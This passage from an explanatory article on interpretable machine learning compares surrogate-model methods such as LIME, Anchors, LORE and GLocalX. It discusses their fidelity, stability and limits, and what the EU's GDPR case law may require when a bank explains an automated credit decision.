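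The surrogates in this experiment were linear models. A tree might have kept more of the network's advantage, because it can represent a sudden rise in costs for one group of patients and a linear model cannot. The experiment shows that a surrogate can have an agreement score of 0.92 and still lose that advantage, but it does not show how often trees do.

A second experiment tested inputs outside the training range. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices using only the middle 80% of incomes, then fitted a linear surrogate. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 within that range but 0.289 for the lowest tenth of incomes. A bank's surrogate could have the same problem at a branch beside a university.

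For the highest tenth of incomes, fidelity stayed at about 0.65, but the network's typical error rose from 0.52 to 0.93. The surrogate was less accurate than the network on ordinary incomes but more accurate on these. Because fidelity can stay the same while a network's predictions get much worse, people who use a surrogate to judge whether a model is reliable need to measure accuracy as well.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even perfect scores for reliability and faithfulness would not reveal what causes the outcome. A model can predict repayment from home ownership even if owning a home doesn't cause anyone to repay. To establish a cause, researchers need evidence from outside the model, such as an experiment or a well-supported theory. Oh and Jin accept explanations as a source of hypotheses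 if outside evidence supports them, which is also the most defensible scientific use of a surrogate tree.

### What European law requires of an explanation

The distinction between a summary and a reason may have legal consequences in the European Union. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the case of the customer who could not get a €10-a-month phone contract, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this as a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result.

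The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither the bare algorithm nor a detailed description of every step is adequate. A company cannot avoid its duty by pointing to the complexity of its system. The explanation is meant to let people give their view of the decision and contest it. If the company believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

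The judgment does not mention surrogate models, so any conclusion about them is an inference. A small tree would meet the demand for a short and intelligible account much better than the full model. But the bank applied its model, not the tree, so the tree may not describe what was "actually applied". A tree that gives a different decision for the customer would almost certainly fail. The facts of the case support this reading, because the credit agency had given the customer information that suggested very good credit standing, although the actual assessment led to a refusal. The court held that the agency must explain how it reached the actual result.

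A tree that gives the correct decision could also fail if it names the wrong data. A refused tenant who read the home-ownership tree would think the bank had considered home ownership, which its model did not use. The tenant might then contest the wrong point, or provide proof of ownership that could not change the result. High average fidelity would not fix this, since the right belongs to one person and concerns one decision.

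An approximate tree alone therefore probably does not meet the court's standard. It might form part of an adequate explanation if the bank queried the model to confirm that each factor in the customer's rule had affected the decision. But the bank may not need a tree. The court suggests it may be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, and the bank can find that out by changing the data and running its own model again.

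## Explanations that work on any model and cover one decision at a time

A family of methods that responds to both complaints from 2018 also works by changing an applicant's data and running the model again. A program makes many variations of one input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results. These methods are model-agnostic. The simple model can be much smaller than a global tree because it has to match the opaque model only near a single input.

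### LIME and Anchors

The best-known method of this kind is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. As Sokol (2020) explains in *LIMETREE*, it first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as regions of a picture, words of a text or brackets of values in a table. Each variation keeps some parts and changes the others, so a list of ones and zeros can describe it. LIME then fits a linear model $g$ to the opaque model's outputs by minimising

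$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here $z$ is a variation, $z'$ is its list of ones and zeros, and $\pi(z)$ is a weight that shrinks with distance from the original input. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises linear models that use many parts.

Suppose the bank's model gives the clerk a 0.9 probability of refusal. The probability is 0.8 if only the age bracket changes, 0.3 if only the income bracket changes, and 0.2 if both change. A linear model fits these four outputs exactly, with a weight of 0.6 for income and 0.1 for age, so LIME would present income as the main reason. But suppose instead that the probability falls to 0.1 whether either bracket changes or both do. If all four cases count equally, the best linear model gives each input a weight of 0.4. It estimates 0.7 for the clerk instead of 0.9, and −0.1 for an applicant with both changes, although a probability can't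 be negative.

Anchors, a 2018 method from the same three researchers, produces a rule instead of weights. It adds conditions to the rule until the model gives the same decision for an estimated 95% or more of the variations that meet them. "Clerk with an income of at most 900" would be an anchor if the model refused nearly all such applicants regardless of age or car ownership. Guidotti and colleagues object that Anchors requires someone to divide columns such as income into brackets beforehand, and that it has no obvious way to show which changes would reverse the decision.

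### LORE step by step

LORE, the method of Guidotti and colleagues, provides both a rule and a list of changes. For the clerk, it works as follows:

1. Make 500 copies of the application and vary them over ten generations with a genetic algorithm. In each generation, the program keeps the best-scoring copies, swaps values between some of them, and replaces some values with random ones from the data.
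2. Do this twice, once favouring variations that the bank's model refuses and once favouring variations that it grants.
3. Grow a decision tree on the resulting 1,000 cases, using the model's decisions as labels.
4. Turn the clerk's route through the tree into a rule.
5. Among the routes that end in the opposite decision, keep those that require the fewest changes.

In the search for granted variations, the score of a variation $z$ of the clerk's application $x$ is

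$$\text{score}(z)=\mathbf 1[f(z)\neq f(x)]+\big(1-d(x,z)\big)-\mathbf 1[z=x]$$

where $d$ is a distance between 0 and 1. If the model grants a variation with an income of 950, at a distance of 0.05, that variation scores 1.95. A granted variation at a distance of 0.4 scores 1.6, any refused variation scores less than 1, and an exact copy scores 0. The search therefore collects granted applications that closely resemble the clerk's. Many of the cases end up near the boundary between the two decisions, which is where the tree needs them.

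In the loan tree, the clerk fails only one condition on the route for young clerks who earn more than 900, and one on the route for young employers. The clerk fails two on the route for people over 25 who earn more than 1,500, so LORE leaves that route out. LORE does not check whether a change is possible. Guidotti and colleagues give the example of a defendant rated as high risk, who would get a lower rating by being over 40 or by being Native American. Neither is useful advice, although the second should prompt an auditor to test whether the model uses race.

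The suggested changes are also much less reliable than the rule. Across all of Guidotti and colleagues' tests, the tree matched the model on 96% of the cases it was meant to explain, but the two agreed only 59% of the time once the suggested changes were applied. If the bank promised the clerk a loan at an income just above 900, the model might well reject the application again. The bank can check this by querying the model once with the new income.

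### LORE against a single global tree

Guidotti and colleagues compared LORE with one global tree on several data sets. The figures below are averages over three opaque models: a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes with a curved boundary).

| Data | Method | Agreement on the explained case | Fidelity (F1) | Depth of tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
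| German credit | LORE | 0.925 | 0.988 | 4.95 |
| German credit | Global tree | 0.880 | 0.571 | 6 |
| COMPAS | LORE | 0.942 | 0.992 | 4.72 |
| COMPAS | Global tree | 0.902 | 0.935 | 12 |

LORE's much higher F1 on German credit is not directly comparable with the global tree's, because the two scores come from different inputs. LORE was scored on the artificial neighbours used to train each small tree, while the global tree was scored on the 200 real applicants in the test set. F1 also depends on the mix of decisions. If the global tree and the model both refuse 16 applicants, both grant 160 and disagree on 24, they agree on 88% of cases, but F1 for refusals is only 32/56, or 0.571. LORE's neighbours are about half refusals and half grants. With the same 12% of disagreements spread evenly over such a set, F1 would be 0.88.

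Agreement on the explained case is the fairer comparison because both methods are tested on the same people. On this measure, LORE leads by 4.5 percentage points on German credit, or about nine of the 200 applicants, and by 4 points on COMPAS. But the comparison still isn't quite even, because the global tree had only 200 applicants and no invented cases to train on, while LORE generated 1,000 neighbours for each explanation. The tree did benefit from being trained on the same applicants it had to explain. Invented cases like TREPAN's might have helped it close part of the gap.

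The difference in length is clearer, at least on COMPAS. A defendant's rule from the global tree could contain up to 12 conditions, while LORE's trees were less than five questions deep on average. These results support the claim that an explanation built for one decision matches the model better near that decision, but the gain in agreement is modest.

### What a local explanation depends on

The explanation can depend on how wide a neighbourhood is chosen. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, measured the typical error of LIME's linear model on credit data with 15 columns. For a neural network that outputs probabilities, the error was 0.032 in a very narrow neighbourhood and 0.650 at LIME's default width. They argue that the default is too wide to count as local.

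Changing the width can even reverse an explanation. Poyiadzi and colleagues explained one decision of a neural network that separates two interlocking crescents of points, using linear models fitted to circles of different sizes around the same point. The first input had a positive weight in the largest circle and a negative weight in the smaller ones. If the decision were about a loan and the input were income, the applicant could be told that a higher income helps or that it hurts, depending on the width. The researchers recommend fitting models over a range of widths, and repeating each fit on new samples, to find where the weights stabilize.

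Repeating a method at the same width can also change the explanation, because the neighbours are drawn at random. Guidotti and colleagues ran LORE and Anchors ten times on each case and compared which columns the rules used. Their similarity score is the number of columns that two rules share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, if one run's rule uses age, job and income and another's uses age, job and car, the score is 2/4, or 0.5. For neural networks and support vector machines, LORE's average scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.87 and Anchors' from 0.32 to 0.79.

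Different methods can also explain the same decision differently. For one German credit applicant, Anchors gave a critical credit history and a loan of at most 18 months as the grounds for the decision. LORE also gave the credit history, but its other grounds were home ownership, no other debtors and a loan amount above 836. Both rules may be right, since each describes conditions under which the model usually makes the same decision, but they would give the applicant different impressions of what mattered.

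Like TREPAN, LORE draws replacement values for each column separately, so some of the neighbours may describe people who are unlikely to exist. Shrestha and colleagues mention variants of LIME that try to avoid this, such as MPS-LIME, which takes account of relations between columns. Their own method samples in every direction around the applicant without taking account of these relations.

Even a perfect local explanation does not show which other cases it applies to, so Poyiadzi and colleagues treat coverage as a third goal alongside fidelity and simplicity. Collecting many local rules does not solve the problem. In *GLocalX*, Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021) pooled 1,515 LORE rules for a random forest trained on COMPAS data. The pool matched the forest on only 65.8% of new cases, because rules that were accurate near one defendant gave wrong answers for others.

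### Replacing LIME's linear model

A linear model is often too simple even for a small neighbourhood, but a tree is not always better. Guidotti and colleagues compared LORE, which fits a tree, with LIME, which fits a linear model. LORE matched the predictions of random forests more often than LIME did on all three data sets, but LIME matched those of neural networks more often on two of the three.

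Sokol's method, LIMETREE, describes inputs with ones and zeros, as LIME does, but fits a single tree that predicts the probabilities of several classes at once. This prevents the contradictions that can arise between explanations when LIME fits a separate model for each class. A picture divided into eight regions has only 256 combinations of covered and uncovered regions, so a tree with one leaf for each combination reproduces the model's outputs on all of them exactly. This guarantee fails for tables because, for example, one income bracket contains many incomes that the model may treat differently.

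The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, since a tree with 256 leaves just lists the model's outputs for partly blackened pictures. For smaller trees, at two-thirds of the full depth, LIMETREE's squared error for the top class on ImageNet pictures was 0.006, compared with 0.037 for LIME. In a pilot study with eight people, too few for a firm conclusion, participants answered 25% more questions about the model correctly with LIMETREE. They all rated LIME as easy or very easy to use and LIMETREE as difficult or very difficult, so the easier explanation seems to have given them unjustified confidence.

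HF-LIME, developed by Shrestha and colleagues, replaces LIME's linear local model with one built from hinge functions such as $\max(0,\ \text{income}-900)$, which stay at zero up to a threshold and then rise steadily. This suits a model whose approval score is flat below an income of 900 and rises with income above that. HF-LIME also draws its samples directly from the neighbourhood of the case being explained, whereas LIME samples widely and then gives distant cases less weight.

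HF-LIME's error was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's across five data sets, three kinds of model and six neighbourhood widths. LEMON, an earlier method that uses the same sampling but still fits a straight line, had an error 47% lower than LIME's, so better sampling accounts for most of the improvement. On breast cancer data at LIME's default width, LEMON matched the neural network more closely than HF-LIME did, with an error of 0.228 against 0.287. All the test cases were artificial neighbours, so the figures do not measure how well HF-LIME would match a model on real applicants who resemble the one being explained.

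A tree can also change its answer gradually. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, start from an ordinary local tree and replace each yes-or-no question with a smooth function. If $t$ is the threshold for an input $x_j$, the answer becomes

$$\tanh\big(\gamma\,(x_j-t)\big)$$

which is close to −1 well below the threshold, 0 at the threshold and close to 1 well above it. A larger $\gamma$ makes the change more abrupt. Training then adjusts all the questions together to match the opaque model's outputs.

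Bouyahia and Kalogeratos tested this on neural networks for eight data sets, measuring the share of variation in the network's output that each local model reproduced. The smooth tree beat a linear model and an ordinary tree on seven of them. On California house prices, the linear model scored 0.297, the ordinary tree 0.890 and the smooth tree 0.960. The exception was house prices in Ames, Iowa, where the linear model did best, with 0.865 against 0.713 for the smooth tree.

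The smooth tree's explanations were less repeatable on some data. For pictures of handwritten digits, its repeated explanations had an average similarity of 0.816, compared with 0.980 for the linear model. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that this variation can help uncover a more faithful explanation. That might be true for a researcher who compares many runs, but a refused applicant normally gets only one explanation. A smooth tree is also harder to state as a rule, because an applicant near a threshold partly follows both branches.

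### Between one decision and the whole model

A surrogate can divide the inputs into a few regions and use a simple model in each, instead of explaining one case or all cases at once. *Interpretation of black box models using tree-based surrogate models* (Loibl, 2023) compares four algorithms that grow decision trees to make this division. Each leaf contains a model that adds up separate effects of the inputs, so the tree needs to split only where the effect of one input depends on another. For example, if savings raise the score of employees but not of employers, one split on the applicant's job is enough.

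Such a tree can represent a slanted boundary that an ordinary tree can only approximate in steps. If the bank's model computes its score by adding income and savings, a single leaf reproduces it exactly. But when the effect of one input changes smoothly with another, as when income matters slightly more with each year of age, Loibl found that all four algorithms needed many regions to match the model closely, which made the trees hard to interpret. Two of the algorithms, SLIM and GUIDE, did best when effects differed between distinct groups.

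Setzu and colleagues instead merge local rules into global ones. Their program, GLocalX, repeatedly tries to merge the two sets of rules that cover the most similar cases. When two rules give the same decision, it usually loosens their conditions. For example, "refuse office clerks aged 50 or over" and "refuse anyone aged 40 or over" become "refuse anyone aged 40 or over". When two rules conflict, it keeps the more faithful one and narrows the other. GLocalX accepts a merger only if a combined score for fidelity and simplicity doesn't get worse, and it discards the least faithful rules at the end.

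Narrowing a rule can remove cases that the other rule doesn't cover. Suppose the more faithful rule refuses people aged 25 or over who ask for at least 10,000, and the less faithful rule accepts people aged 20 or over who ask for more than 8,000. GLocalX narrows each condition separately, so the less faithful rule now covers only ages 20 to 25 and amounts from 8,000 to 10,000. A 30-year-old who asks for 9,000 met only the less faithful rule before and now meets neither, so the program falls back on the most common decision.

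The table gives fidelity on new cases, with the number of rules in brackets. The small tree has at most four levels of questions.

| Data and opaque model | GLocalX | Small tree | Full tree | All local rules pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, neural network | 0.912 (5) | 0.908 (28) | 0.917 (1,068) | 0.880 (6,838) |
| COMPAS, random forest | 0.870 (6) | 0.886 (30) | 0.906 (452) | 0.658 (1,515) |
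| Tax fraud, random forest | 0.854 (26) | 0.836 (28) | 0.853 (976) | 0.794 (2,013) |
| German credit, random forest | 0.786 (2) | 0.796 (28) | 0.830 (76) | 0.766 (210) |

Merging clearly improves on pooling and usually produces a very short list of rules, but the merged rules do not match the opaque models much better than a small global tree does. The German credit result may be weaker than it looks. A version of GLocalX without access to real data also scored exactly 0.766 there, which suggests that 0.766 may be the share of applicants who get the forest's most common decision. If so, the two merged rules agree with the forest only two percentage points more often than always giving that decision would.

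### Training a network to stay close to a tree

*Tree regularisation*, introduced in *Beyond Sparsity* (2017), changes how a network learns so that a small tree can imitate it, whereas all the methods so far leave the opaque model as it is. During training, a program grows a tree that copies the network's current decisions and calculates the average number of questions needed to decide a case. Training then minimises the network's prediction error plus a penalty proportional to this average.

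Training uses gradients, but the average has no usable gradient because the tree changes in jumps. The solution is to train a second, small network to estimate the average from the main network's weights, and to use that estimate's gradient instead.

A strong penalty on a single tree can make the network too simple to predict well. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses a separate tree for each region of the data, such as surgical and non-surgical patients, and penalises mainly the most complicated regions. Penalising the sum of the trees' lengths would not work well. If one region needs two questions on average and another needs eight, giving everyone in the first region the same answer reduces the sum as much as cutting the second from eight to six. Training could then oversimplify the first region and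 leave the second as complicated as before.

In an artificial task with 250 noisy training points, an ordinary network was right on 83.0% of new points. A penalty on one global tree raised this to 84.5%, and the regional penalty raised it to 93.1%. The average case needed 17.9 questions with the ordinary network, 6.3 with the global penalty and 8.2 with the regional one. Simplifying a model can evidently make it more accurate if it would otherwise fit noise.

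On six real data sets, including ones on intensive care and HIV treatment, the trees agreed with their networks on 87.6% to 91.0% of cases, with an average of 89%. Wu and colleagues do not want perfect agreement, since the network should be able to differ from the tree on difficult cases. But a doctor may most need an accurate explanation for those cases. The average also isn't high for a surrogate, since Craven's TREPAN trees did at least as well on networks that weren't trained to be simple, although the tasks were different. A stronger penalty brings agreement close to 100% but lowers accuracy.

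Two specialists reviewed the medical trees. An intensive-care doctor confirmed that mental status was a key factor in the tree for ventilation. An HIV specialist preferred the network's tree to one trained directly on the same region's patients, because the network's tree used more genetic information about the virus. Both doctors found the trees plausible and useful, but their opinions don't show that the trees were faithful. A bank that buys its model from a vendor can't use this approach, because it requires training a new network.

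### Using a readable model from the start

Rudin would avoid all these approximations by making the decisions with a readable model. How much accuracy this loses depends on the task, and direct comparisons are scarce. Setzu and colleagues trained ordinary decision trees on the same records as their opaque models. On income data, the tree was right 81.3% of the time and the opaque models 86.0% to 86.8%. On tax fraud, the tree scored 84.8% and the forest 90.0%. On COMPAS, the tree scored 58.7%, within the opaque models' range of 54.8% to 61.1%. On German credit, the tree was more accurate than the forest, at 89.6% compared with 75.3%.

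These figures are weak evidence. The German credit test included only 89 people, and another set of results in the same paper gives quite different accuracies for what appear to be the same opaque models. The trees were also not readable. The one for income had 5,452 rules, so its 5-point loss does not show how much accuracy a model that a person could follow would lose.

In the results from earlier sections, Vidal and colleagues' pruned trees for COMPAS were as accurate as the forests, and the X-ray network that scores each patch separately performed almost as well as a standard CNN, so even an image model can sometimes have a readable final step. But Eshbaugh's neural network predicted medical insurance costs better than a linear model, and Craven found several tasks on which networks outperformed ordinary trees.

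A transparent model therefore seems to give up little accuracy when a few meaningful columns hold most of the usable information, and more when the outcome depends on many inputs in combination. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos note that tree-based models have long done better than neural networks on tables, but the strongest are usually forests and other ensembles, which are also opaque. A bank can measure the difference for its own loans by training a small tree on the same repayment records as its forest and comparing their accuracy on later loans. If they are about equally accurate, the bank can use the tree instead of having to explain the forest.
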